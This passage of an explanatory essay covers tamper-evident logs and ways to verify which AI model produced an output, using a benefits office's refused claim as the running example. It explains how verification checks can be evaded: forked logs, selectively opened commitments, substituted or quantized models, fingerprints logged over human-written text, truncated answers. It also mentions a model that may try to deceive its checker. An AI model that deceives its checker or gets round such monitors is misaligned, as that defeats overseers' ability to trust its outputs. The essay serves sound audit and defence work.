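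Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed successor, would close the gap left by signed promises. According to Transparency.dev, an authority logs a certificate before signing anything, and the certificate contains an inclusion proof and countersignatures for the browser to check. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, 2026) was still a working draft in April. Google (2026) is testing the design with Cloudflare, with an ordinary certificate as a backup for every connection, and plans to start setting it up for public use in early 2027. Chrome also planned to start taking applications in July 2026 for a test list of countersigners (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*).

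Public witnesses are at an earlier stage. In April 2026, Google listed witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production. In June, IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reported that IPng, a network operator, was in the same position. Transparency.dev counted 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built computers kept by volunteers, but all of them depend on TrustFabric's reputation. The benefits office would probably struggle to find several independent witnesses that guarantee their service. One proposal for AI logs, 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), describes countersigned logs for AI agents, but it is an independent submission and not a standard.

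Even an honest operator may have to abandon a log because of a mistake. A software bug put incorrect data into one of IPng's trees in 2025. Correcting the entries would have changed the root, so IPng retired the tree and started another.

### Whom the claimant has to trust

Under RFC 3161, the standard for timestamping authorities, the office sends a digest and the authority returns it with the time and a signature. A dishonest authority, or a thief with its key, could sign a false time. Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates were meant to reduce this danger. An honest authority will still date two conflicting roots, because it does not check whether they belong to the same log.

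| Anchor | Whom or what the claimant has to trust | Can the office anchor two logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed root sent to the tribunal | The tribunal, to keep the root and show it to her | Yes, if the recipients never compare roots |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority, to sign the right time and protect its key | Yes, with a valid timestamp for each |
| Log with witnesses | Enough witnesses to make two quorums impossible | Only if enough witnesses cheat |
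| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and preserve old entries | Yes, from a second account |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether anchoring a log's roots on a blockchain exposes forks. They anchored the roots of a 10,000-event log, used a separate recorder to produce versions forked at ten different positions, and compared the roots of those versions with the anchored ones. The check detected all the forks with anchoring and none without it.

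The score of zero applies to an auditor who has only one log and nothing to compare it with. Emailing a root to the tribunal would have exposed the same forks, but the paper did not test signed digests or timestamping authorities. The forked log also seems to have had no anchor of its own. If the office anchored both logs from different accounts, the auditor would need to know which account counted. In the paper, the operator identifies its account separately, for example in a signed statement, and the first anchor for each batch is the valid one.

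Each anchor covers a batch of events, so smaller batches cost more but leave less of the log open to change. These are the paper's figures for 100,000 events, at one event a second:

| Events per batch | Time unprotected | Cost on a layer-2 chain | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

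A layer-2 chain processes transactions more cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the work per anchor on a test network and converted it into dollars at assumed fees. The assumed fee per unit of work was 3,000 times higher on Ethereum than on the layer-2 chain, which accounts for the whole difference in cost.

Anchoring 2,000 events a day in batches of 100 would cost the benefits office about five cents a day on the layer-2 chain or $138 on Ethereum. Over an eight-hour day, each batch would take 24 minutes to fill instead of 100 seconds. A single anchor each evening would cost about $7 on Ethereum, but staff could change any of that day's entries until then.

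### Does a public chain need no prior agreement?

Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that a public chain is the only one of these anchors that works without prior agreement between the parties to a dispute. This is true only in the narrow sense that the claimant and the office do not have to choose an intermediary together. The claimant still has to find out which chain, contract and account the office used. The other anchors can also work without prior agreement. For example, a tribunal that had never heard of a timestamping authority in March can investigate it in September and decide whether to trust its signature.

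The advantage of a public chain is that no single company should be able to backdate an entry. But many layer-2 chains depend on one operator to put transactions in order. If that operator refuses an anchor, the office may have to submit it through Ethereum, and the log stays exposed in the meantime.

The chain also holds only the root, so the claimant still needs the record, the path connecting it to the root, and a decryption key if the office encrypted the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the parties need a separate arrangement for these. Without one, the office can withhold a record and claim to have lost it, as it could with a salt.

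Web logs deal with this partly through outside copies and partly through penalties. Mirrors keep a full copy of a log and countersign its heads, which gives evidence that the data will last, according to *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*. Chrome requires logs to be available 99 per cent of the time (Acer, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, 2025). In a reply in Vasily's *Static CT Logs* (2026), Luke Valenta explained that Chrome had rejected Cloudflare's new logs for the time being because of intermittent outages. A mirror of the benefits office's log would hold only salted commitments, so it would preserve the proofs but not the reasons for refusals. The claimant's own copy would preserve the reasons for claim 4417, and the office could deposit encrypted copies of the other records with the tribunal.

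### Opening only the answer that turned out right

An operator can also mislead people with commitments that are all genuine. Suppose the office wants to advertise that its model can predict tribunal rulings. The tribunal will uphold or dismiss each of ten pending appeals, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results. On 3 March the office writes out all 1,024, commits to each with its own salt, and anchors the digests. After the rulings, it opens the one correct prediction and doesn't mention the rest.

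The revealed prediction matches its digest and the date is genuine, but someone who sees only that prediction will think the office had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it right by luck. The office had in fact committed to all 1,024 possible predictions, so one was certain to be correct. At the paper's assumed fees, anchoring each one separately on a layer-2 chain would cost about $2.35. The office could also put all the predictions in one Merkle tree, anchor only the root, and open the correct one with a proof of ten digests, so a single anchored root doesn't show that the office made only one prediction.

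For claim 4417, the office needs only three digests, for "income too high", "form incomplete" and "granted", and can open whichever suits it in September. Not knowing in March which answers would reach a tribunal no longer prevents this, because the office can prepare all three digests for every claim.

The remedy is one declared log, in which every commitment counts. Before the events, the office publishes the log's name, its public key and the rules for entries. The tribunal then ignores commitments made anywhere else, and witnesses make sure that everyone sees the same log. An office that enters 1,024 predictions now has one right and 1,023 wrong on record. A commitment that the office does not open has to count as wrong, because otherwise it could hide its wrong predictions by losing the salts. Declaring a log is a form of prior agreement, which a public chain needs as much as any other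 anchor does.

The claimant also needs to find every entry about her claim, but the salted commitments hide the claim numbers. Valsorda solved a similar problem for email addresses with a verifiable random function, a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a proof. Each input has exactly one valid output. The office could label every entry with the output for its claim number and give the claimant the label and proof for 4417. If the office had logged three different decisions on her claim, she would find three entries with that label.

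She would have to download the whole log, because an inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the only one or the latest. At 96 bytes per entry, as in Valsorda's log, the 370,000 events between March and September would take up about 36 megabytes. If the office hid a spare refusal under another claim's label, she would not find it, but the office could not present that refusal as the decision on claim 4417.

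## Two meanings of dual attestation

Anchors and witnesses can hold the benefits office to a single version of its log, but only the office recorded the refusal of claim 4417. Whether "dual attestation" helps depends on which of its two meanings is intended. It can mean that one digest covers two records of the same event, such as the model's answer and a caseworker's correction. The office then cannot substitute a different correction later. It can also mean that two parties vouch for one record, as when the office and the claimant both sign the refusal. Only this second kind gives the tribunal evidence from someone other than the office that the record was true when the office wrote it.

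### How MathLedger joins reasoning to the interface

Abdullah uses the term for a joint digest. The preprint of January 2026 describes MathLedger, a prototype that works in steps called epochs. In each epoch, a model attempts some reasoning, and a checking program passes it, fails it or abstains. The system then computes two Merkle roots. The reasoning root rₜ covers the reasoning, written in a standard form. The interface root uₜ covers what happened on the user's side, including page contents, logs and confirmations. One digest joins them:

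Hₜ = Hash("EPOCH:" ‖ rₜ ‖ uₜ)

If the benefits office treated each day as an epoch, rₜ for 3 March would cover the two refusals and the grader's verdict (events 3, 5 and 7). The interface root, uₜ, would cover the two claims as they arrived and the caseworker's correction (events 2, 4 and 6). If staff later replaced the correction with a note agreeing with the refusal, uₜ would change, and so would Hₜ.

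The joint digest does not show which correction belongs to which answer. *MathLedger Field Manual* (Abdullah, 2026) gives each user action a field for the digest of the item it concerns, so event 6 could contain the digest of event 5. Without that field, the office could claim that the caseworker had corrected some other answer.

MathLedger also keeps a ledger of the proofs that the checker accepted. Each block has a Merkle root Rₜ over the sorted identifiers of its proofs, and a hash chain links the blocks:

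Lₜ = Hash(Lₜ₋₁ ‖ Rₜ)

The verdicts also drive the policy update, which should make policies that cause fewer failures and abstentions more likely. Abdullah scores a policy by its epistemic risk, J(π) = Pr[V(e) ≠ 1], the probability that an attempt does not pass the checker. This fits poorly with the stated aim of rewarding a system for knowing its limits. A model that passes 70 of 100 attempts and abstains on 30 has a risk of 0.30, while one that passes 75 and fails 25 has a risk of 0.25, so the model that guesses instead of abstaining scores better. The update rule could treat failures and abstentions differently, but Abdullah does not specify its form.

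Abdullah also wants evidence of when the system should not update. Suppose the office forbids any nightly update that moves a weight by more than 0.1, and the training program proposes lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.35. Under Abdullah's design, the recorder would tag the proposal as an inadmissible update and store the digest of the rules in force. An auditor could then see that a rule had kept the old weight in place and that nobody had just discarded the correction. A replay program rejects the evidence if a tag is missing or invalid, or if the rules do not match their digest. It cannot detect a blocked update that nobody logged. The rules in the released version are placeholders.

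### The two proofs and their premises

Abdullah's binding lemma is that nobody can feasibly find a different pair of roots with the same Hₜ. It assumes that the hash function is collision-resistant, that each root is exactly 32 bytes long, and that the prefix marks this use of the hash function. The input is therefore always 70 bytes: six for the prefix and 32 for each root. Different pairs give different inputs, so two pairs with the same Hₜ would be a collision. The argument is sound, though it doesn't need the prefix, which stops anyone from passing off the input as another kind of record. Hₜ binds only the roots, so whether the records underneath are also bound depends on how the system builds its Merkle trees.

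The tamper-evidence proposition has a weaker proof. Abdullah assumes that blocks are append-only and that the hash function is collision-resistant, and concludes that accepted knowledge only grows and that any altered ledger has a different head. The first conclusion restates the append-only premise. An office that rewrites its ledger breaks that premise, so the result does not limit what such an office can do.

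For the second conclusion, Abdullah takes the first block that differs between the two ledgers. Its Merkle root must differ, the argument goes, because the construction is deterministic, and so the digests that depend on it differ as well. But determinism only guarantees that the same block always gives the same root. To get from different blocks to different roots, the proof needs two further premises:

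- Each proof's identifier must depend on its whole record, including the verdict. If the identifiers were serial numbers, the office could turn a fail into a pass without changing Rₜ.
- The tree must never give two lists the same root, as Bitcoin's tree did.

Both are easy to satisfy. According to MathLedger's *Version v0.2.6* (2026), the software hashes each reasoning artifact into a leaf and marks leaves and inner nodes differently. It also gives reasoning and interface records separate tags, so nobody can move a record from one list to the other without changing its digest.

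Somebody outside the office must also hold the original head. Abdullah has the system publish Hₜ but names no outside holder for Lₜ.

### What the formulas leave out

Abdullah concludes that the lemma and the proposition together make "every aspect of the system's state" tamper-evident. This is too strong, because Hₜ contains no epoch number, no previous digest, and no digest of the policy before or after the update.

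Hₜ has no epoch number or previous digest, so it has no place in a sequence. The ledger chain gives an order only for accepted proofs, because uₜ does not go into Lₜ. In the manual, Abdullah also uses Rₜ for the reasoning root in Hₜ. If the two roots are the same, an auditor can use Rₜ to match each Hₜ to a block in the chain, unless two epochs have the same Rₜ. On 3 March, the office's log has only one verdict, a fail. If 4 March also brings no passes, both days have the same empty Rₜ, and the office could swap their interface records. The caseworker's correction would then seem to have arrived after the nightly update, which would excuse the office for ignoring it.

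The definitions in the preprint suggest that rₜ and Rₜ are different roots. If they are, the formulas don't connect Hₜ to the chain. In the manual, Abdullah relies on timestamps, sequence numbers and one-time random numbers inside the records to detect replayed material. That could work, but an auditor would have to open the records to learn their order.

The missing policy digests matter more for claim 4417. Suppose the office says in September that the update on 3 March lowered the income weight to 0.48. At that weight, the claimant would have scored 0.8 − 0.816 = −0.016 the next morning, and the model would have refused her again. With the true weight of 0.45, the model would have approved her. Hₜ is consistent with either weight. An auditor who knew the starting weights, the update rule and the step size could calculate the result from the verdicts, but Hₜ fixes none of the three.

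It is also unclear where failed attempts go. In the preprint, Abdullah keeps failures and abstentions out of the ledger and stores them as a separate layer of evidence, but in the manual, the system records all attempts and failures in the ledger. MathLedger's *How the Demo Explains Itself* describes an online demonstration in which abstentions count towards the reasoning root. At the benefits office, the fail on claim 4418 moved the weight, so a ledger of passes alone would omit the reason for the update.

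### A corrected record for 3 March

The office can fill these gaps with a longer input to the same hash function:

Eₜ = Hash("OFFICE-EPOCH:" ‖ t ‖ Eₜ₋₁ ‖ rₜ ‖ uₜ ‖ gₜ ‖ wₜ ‖ wₜ₊₁)

If the office started its log on 1 January and closes one epoch a day, 3 March is epoch 62.

| Field | Content on 3 March | What the office can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| t | 62 | Present the record as another day's |
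| Eₜ₋₁ | The digest for 2 March | Drop, insert or reorder days |
| rₜ | Root over events 3, 5 and 7, including the fail | Change an answer or a verdict |
| uₜ | Root over events 2, 4 and 6 | Change a claim or a correction |
| gₜ | Root over the rules, step size, training settings and blocked updates | Change the rules to suit the result |
| wₜ | Digest of the weights 0.8 and 0.5 | Claim that the day began with another model |
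| wₜ₊₁ | Digest of the weights 0.8 and 0.45 | Claim that the update had another result |

The epoch number is always eight bytes long and every digest is 32, so the input can be read in only one way. A model with two weights is easy to guess, so its digest needs a salt. If the office uses one salt for each version of the weights, the digest of wₜ₊₁ on 3 March must match the digest of wₜ on 4 March. A mismatch would show that somebody changed the model between logged updates.

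The office still has to give E₆₂ to someone outside that evening. The record also commits the office only to what it said about the weights, so an auditor has to rerun the update to check whether it turns 0.5 into 0.45.

In the manual, Abdullah sketches a different extension that adds a third root Aₜ over an AI agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it touched. The formula would become Hash("EPOCH:" ‖ Rₜ ‖ Uₜ ‖ Aₜ). This would cover more of the agent's behaviour but still leave out the order of epochs and the weights.

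### What the MathLedger experiments tested

Abdullah reports that an auditing program verified 100 blocks from one snapshot with full coverage. The preprint describes no attempt to tamper with those blocks, so the result mainly shows that the software computed its digests consistently.

The learning experiments used synthetic data and a synthetic stand-in for Lean, the proof checker that Abdullah plans to use later. The stand-in's verdicts did not block anything. "Fail-closed" therefore means only that when an alarm goes off, the system caps the claims it makes about its own results, but the run continues.

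One experiment compared runs with learning on (a rate of 0.1) and off (a rate of 0). In both, the measure of success oscillated around the decision threshold, and every run failed the variance gate, an alarm for results that vary too much. Abdullah counts this as a success because the alarms were supposed to go off under bad conditions. But an alarm that goes off on every run gives no evidence that it would stay off on a good one. The manual describes a later attempt to bring the variance within bounds, and Abdullah reports that every run set off the alarm again.

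The two documents also differ on the comparison between learning and no learning. In the manual, dated 1 January, Abdullah reports a higher average success rate with learning on, repeated across three pairs of runs. In the preprint, dated 6 January, Abdullah claims no improvement from the same experiment. The later, more cautious account seems safer to rely on. It does not include claims that the system reasons, that its learning converges, that its thresholds are right, or that the results carry over to other data or to real use.

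The online demonstration implements only part of the preprint's design. MathLedger's *Invariants Status* lists no proof checker and no learning loop, and the only working validator checks simple sums such as 2 + 2 = 4. The demonstration also omits the "EPOCH:" prefix. This is probably harmless, but an auditor who used the preprint's formula would get the wrong digest for every honest record.

A user can download an evidence pack with the records and their digests, and a program then recomputes the digests. MathLedger's *Version v0.2.13* describes a self-test with one valid pack and two tampered ones, and the program classifies all three correctly. Both tampered packs contain digests that do not match, so the test does not cover a forger who recomputes every digest. MathLedger claims in its explanation of the demonstration that nobody can tamper with the evidence undetected, but this is therefore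 true only if the auditor already has the true Hₜ.

This weakness matters less because Abdullah assumes an honest operator. Abdullah wants to catch rules that change without a trace and people who later reinterpret what the rules allowed. The threat model excludes tampering with the system's runtime environment. In the manual, Abdullah does expect the model to try to deceive its checker. MathLedger is therefore designed for an honest operator with a possibly deceptive model, while the claimant fears the reverse.

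### Receipts that the office and the claimant both sign

Computing the joint digest Hₜ requires no secret key, so an office with all the records can invent a caseworker's correction, recompute uₜ and Hₜ, and publish the result that evening. The caseworker could prove the forgery only if she had kept something of her own that contradicted it. MathLedger's explanation also claims that "Neither party can unilaterally modify the record" because Hₜ covers both human actions and machine reasoning, but only a second party could provide that protection.

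A countersigned receipt gives the other party something to keep. For claim 4417, it could work like this:

1. The claimant's phone signs her form, which states an income of 1,700, together with a random number that makes this submission unique.
2. The office signs a record containing the digest of her signed form, its answer and reason, the date, the entry's number in the log, and the digest of the weights. It sends her the record and the answer.
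3. She checks that the record matches her form and the answer, then signs it and returns her signature.

Each side keeps a copy of the form, the record and the signatures. In September, the office cannot change the reason to "form incomplete", because she holds its signature on "income too high". She also cannot claim she declared an income of 1,500, because the office holds her signature on 1,700.

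One party always has to sign last and can refuse to. If the claimant never completes step 3, the office lacks proof that she received the answer, but each side still has the other's signature on what matters most. Her signature also covers only what she saw, which was the form and the answer but not the weights. The tribunal therefore has only the office's word for which model produced the refusal.

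Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a receipt with one signature. The operator signs digests of the request, the output and the weights, along with a timestamp and a sequence number. This is an individual internet draft, not a standard, with a printed expiry date of 2 October 2026.

Sharif argues that the operator then cannot deny its output and the user cannot claim to have sent a different request. The first claim holds as long as the user can prove whose key made the signature, but the second does not follow, because the user has signed nothing. Suppose the office signs a record saying that the claimant declared an income of 2,700, while she has a form that says 1,700. The tribunal cannot tell whether the office misrecorded her form or she changed it afterwards. It could tell if she had signed the original form and the office or an outsider had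 kept the signed copy.

The draft's rules for keys also suit a check made within minutes better than an appeal six months later. Sharif recommends replacing the keys that sign outputs at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list 30 days after it is replaced. By September, the claimant would have to get the March key from the office's own archive. She can avoid this by saving the deployment record in March, because it contains the output key and is signed with a longer-lived key.

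Revocation is a bigger problem because, under the draft, users must reject any output signed with a key that the operator has revoked as compromised. An office that regretted its March refusals could report the key stolen and disown all of them. If the claimant had asked an outside service to timestamp her receipt in March, she could at least show that the signature existed long before the office reported the key stolen. The tribunal would then need a rule that later revocations do not cancel earlier signatures.

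### When two recorders count as two witnesses

Some claimants won't manage keys and receipts, so the second party could instead be another recorder. Suppose the ministry runs the web portal that carries forms to the office and answers back to claimants. The portal logs both as they pass through, and the office keeps its own log. An auditor who finds the same income and reason in both logs has better evidence than either log provides alone, on three conditions.

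Each recorder must observe the event directly. If the portal copies its entries from the office's log, it will also copy every mistake and lie. The two operators must not collude, and someone must compare the logs and count a missing entry as a disagreement.

For accidental errors, the value of a second recorder depends on how separate it is from the first. Suppose each recorder enters a wrong income once in 1,000 claims. If their errors are independent, both get the same claim wrong once in a million claims. If one error in ten comes from something they share, such as the same program for reading forms, both are wrong about once in 10,000 claims, a hundred times as often. If they share all their errors, the second recorder catches none of the first one's errors.

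Because deliberate falsification doesn't happen by chance, the number of people who would have to cooperate is a better guide to its risk. Suppose the office runs both recorders, one on the portal and one on the model's server. They may still record the event separately, so they can expose a software fault or tampering by an employee who can reach only one machine. But a manager can order both teams to record the same false income, or the office can privately compare the logs and edit one to match the other before any outsider looks.

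It can give up that last option by having each recorder send its log head to the tribunal before anyone compares the logs. A disagreement would then leave a trace that the office could not remove. This doesn't help if the two teams agree on a false entry before recording it.

Sharif's design links up to five signed records, from the training data to the individual output, but they all depend on the operator's root key. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker with that key could forge the whole chain. The operator already has the key, so the additional signatures give no further assurance to a tribunal that doubts the operator.

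| What goes wrong | Anchored joint digest | Two recorders, both run by the office | Receipt signed by the office and the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the reason in September | Detectable | Detectable, unless the employee can change both logs | Detectable, if she kept her copy |
| A fault records her income as 2,700 | Missed | Detectable, if each recorder reads the form itself | Detectable when she checks the receipt |
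| Managers order a false income into the log that day | Missed | Missed | Detectable when she checks the receipt |
| Managers record the wrong weights | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The office could combine the two meanings of dual attestation by placing the signed receipts among the records under uₜ, so that E₆₂ covers them. Caseworkers could likewise sign their corrections with keys the office does not hold. The office could then no longer invent event 6 on its own, but the caseworker who signs it is an employee and may feel unable to refuse.

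## Replaying an output to test which model produced it

A receipt signed by both sides establishes which answer the claimant received, but the tribunal still has to trust the office about which model produced it. An auditor can test this by running the recorded model on the recorded input and comparing the result with the logged answer. If the office used a different model, the two outputs should usually differ. But two runs of the same large model on the same input can also differ, so the auditor has to know which differences can occur without a change of model.

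### What an output record has to contain

Replaying the two-weight model's output requires only its weights and two numbers from the form. Suppose the office now uses a language model, which writes the decision letter one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the software picks a token using the logits and usually some random numbers. Replaying the letter requires all of the following.

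| Item | For claim 4417 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Their digest, in the number format the office actually ran |
| Software and hardware | Program versions, the type of chip, and how many chips shared the model |
| Full input | The claimant's form, the system prompt (the office's standing instructions to the model) and the template that joins them |
| Outside responses | Web pages the model read, results of database searches, the date and time |
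| Sampling settings | The temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice, and any limits on which tokens the software may pick |
| Random seed | The seed for this letter |
| Output | The exact tokens of the letter |

The digest lets an auditor recognise the right weights but not rebuild them, so the office has to keep the weights too. With eight billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 16 gigabytes. The 184 nightly versions would take about three terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk.

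Leaving out the template can make an honest operator look dishonest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights are public, with a copy the researchers ran themselves. Three diverged noticeably, but two of them used an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

The office must store responses from outside systems because an auditor can't rely on getting the same ones later. If the model looked up the income limit on the ministry's website on 3 March, the ministry may have changed the page by September. Repeating some actions, such as sending a payment, would also do harm. During a replay, the auditor's software therefore answers each of the model's requests from the log. This makes the replay repeatable, but it doesn't show that the page gave the logged limit in March.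 To check that, the auditor needs the ministry's own copy of the page from that date.

### Why the same model can give a different answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the logit for "refused" is 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04. Adding from left to right gives 10.0, because 10.04 rounds back to 10.0 at every step. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 rounds to 10.2. If the logit for "granted" is 10.1, the model grants the claim with the first order and refuses it with the second.

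Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of products and split each sum into parts that they compute in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and the batch (the group of requests that a server processes together). Claim 4417 can therefore get slightly different logits depending on whether it arrives alone or with seven other claims.

Such differences change the text only when two tokens are almost tied. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) tested a faster way of generating text, in which the model checks several drafted tokens at once, so its sums come out slightly different. Of 2,700 answers of 100 tokens each, 94 per cent were identical to the ordinary ones. Wherever an answer diverged, the top two logits had been at most 0.023 apart, compared with a typical gap of 3.0. However, each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest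 of the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one large model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the token with the highest logit.

### Exact reproduction and its cost

Most of this variation is not random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran a range of models on unmodified software and got identical results, down to the last bit, when the chip type, software, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were certain compressed models whose software adds partial sums in whatever order the chip finishes them. An office that avoids such software would need to add only the batch size at each step to the record above.

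In Cankaya's tests, the size of the batch mattered but the content of the other requests did not. This doesn't hold for every system. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of models that convert text into numbers for searching, found that one compressed format changed a text's numbers by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, may choose those parts differently based on the rest of the batch. With such a model, the office would have to store whole batches, and an auditor checking claim 4417 would have to process other people's claims.

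By September the office may have replaced its chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. The program matched all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values compared in one part of a small model. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers.

The other approach is to make the arithmetic independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published routines for this in 2025. According to Cankaya, they reduce throughput by about 20 per cent. The loss can be much larger if only some requests need reproducible answers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 did, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56 per cent, because every request had to use the slower routines. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only 1.8 per cent more delay with purpose-built routines, though this is the developer's own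 figure. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and pads the batches so that the sums are always split in the same way, which gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-independent routines. These tests used different baselines, so their figures are hard to compare, but reproducible answers seem to be practical for an operator that plans its whole system around them.

An auditor should still test a "deterministic" setting before relying on it. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, offer such a setting. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, how the software split long inputs, and whether it reused earlier work, and found mismatched logits in both programs. The results also depended on whether the model generated a text token by token or read it all at once. An auditor who saves time by feeding the finished letter through the model in one pass may therefore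 get slightly different logits than an honest office did when generating it.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

If exact reproduction is not possible, the auditor has to accept some difference and decide how much. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each operation in the model and, if the two sides disagree, narrows the dispute to a single operation. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare the finished text, in a method they call Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"):

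1. The office's software uses the seed to draw a random number gᵢ for each possible token i. It picks the token with the highest score ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature.
2. The auditor feeds the input and the finished letter through the recorded model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the letter.
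3. At each position, the auditor recomputes the scores with the same seed and subtracts the score of the office's token from the highest score. This margin is zero if the auditor would have picked the same token.
4. The auditor caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with those of runs known to be honest.

Suppose the temperature is 1, and at the word that decides claim 4417 the office's logits are 2.50 for "granted" and 2.00 for "refused". The seed adds 0.38 and 0.90, giving scores of 2.88 and 2.90, so the model writes "refused". The auditor's chips give logits of 2.52 and 1.99, so with the same seed the scores are 2.90 and 2.89, and the auditor gets "granted". Rounding can explain the mismatch because the margin is only 0.01, though the tribunal might still want to know that rounding decided the claim. If a manager had typed "refused" where the auditor's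 scores were 4.10 for "granted" and 2.20 for "refused", the margin would be 1.90, which is too large for rounding to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine set-ups and collected about a million tokens from each. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. Others had a fault, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save money. The table shows how well Token-DiFR separated faulty from honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The score counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

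| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache (the model's working memory) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline score for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, was calculated without a limit on false alarms. When the auditor's chips and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

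A refusal letter might be 200 tokens long, which is too short to rule out a 4-bit copy of the model with confidence. The auditor could pool all the letters from 3 March, but this would show only that the office generally used the committed model that day. It might still have used a different model for claim 4417.

The choice of honest runs for comparison matters just as much. These are the results for individual set-ups of Qwen3-30B-A3B, checked on an H200 chip:

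| Set-up | Tokens that match | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, H200 chip | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |
| Honest, A100 chip | 97% | 0.02 |
| Honest, H200 chip with HuggingFace's software | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 0.01 |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 |

The honest run with HuggingFace's software has a larger average margin than the 4-bit copy, so any limit on the average that accepts the honest run also accepts the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace run out of their main comparison for this model because its margins were too large. An auditor should calibrate on the hardware and software that the office declared in March, or the office could explain away a cheaper model as a different set-up. A high match rate is also weak evidence by itself. The last row shows that 85 per cent of tokens match even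 with the wrong seed, because the model is often nearly certain of the next token.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes before its logits. They differ slightly between two models even when both pick the same token, so they carry more information per token than the text does. In Activation-DiFR, the office and the auditor use a shared seed to create the same random matrix P, which compresses a vector a of thousands of activations into a few numbers, f = Pa. The office logs f when it generates the letter. The auditor later computes its own version, f̂, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have compressed values that are far apart too.

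With the same limit on false alarms, this method scored 0.985 for 4-bit weights after two tokens and 0.998 for an 8-bit cache after 16 tokens, again on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so one letter is enough to detect either. The method also needs little storage. In the hardest test, with different chips on each side, it used 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999. At that rate, a thousand 200-token letters a day would add about 1.5 megabytes to the log daily.

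But activations don't show whether the model generated the text. A manager could write the refusal, run the committed model over it, and log the resulting fingerprints. The auditor's fingerprints would match because the model did process that text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using both methods when the stakes are high, since Token-DiFR checks each word against the seed.

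### TOPLOC and the checks around it

TOPLOC is an earlier fingerprinting method that Prime Intellect, an AI company, used on a large scale in May 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers' computers generated the practice answers for training a model with 32 billion weights. Each computer checked the SHA-256 digest of its downloaded weights before starting, then recorded a fingerprint of the model's final activations every 32 tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest activations and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Recording the fingerprints reduced throughput by about 1 per cent, and a trusted checker could verify an answer up to 100 times faster than a volunteer could generate it.

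The volunteers earned rewards for valid answers, so the company added checks for ways of saving work that fingerprints would miss:

- An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end token, and the end token needed a probability above 0.1. This stopped volunteers from cutting answers short at an unlikely point.
- The checker looked at how probable each chosen token was under the real model. Most should be close to 1. If a smaller model had written the answer and the real one had only read it, a second cluster would appear near 0.
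- A formula based on the volunteer's address and the training step chose the questions, so nobody could pick easy ones.

The first two checks still allow some cheating. A volunteer could end an answer wherever the end token had a probability of, say, 0.15, even though the model would usually have continued. A shared seed would have determined whether the answer should end there.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it misses small changes such as quantization. The disagreement seems to be about the threshold. TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, and when Karvonen and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly within a few tokens.

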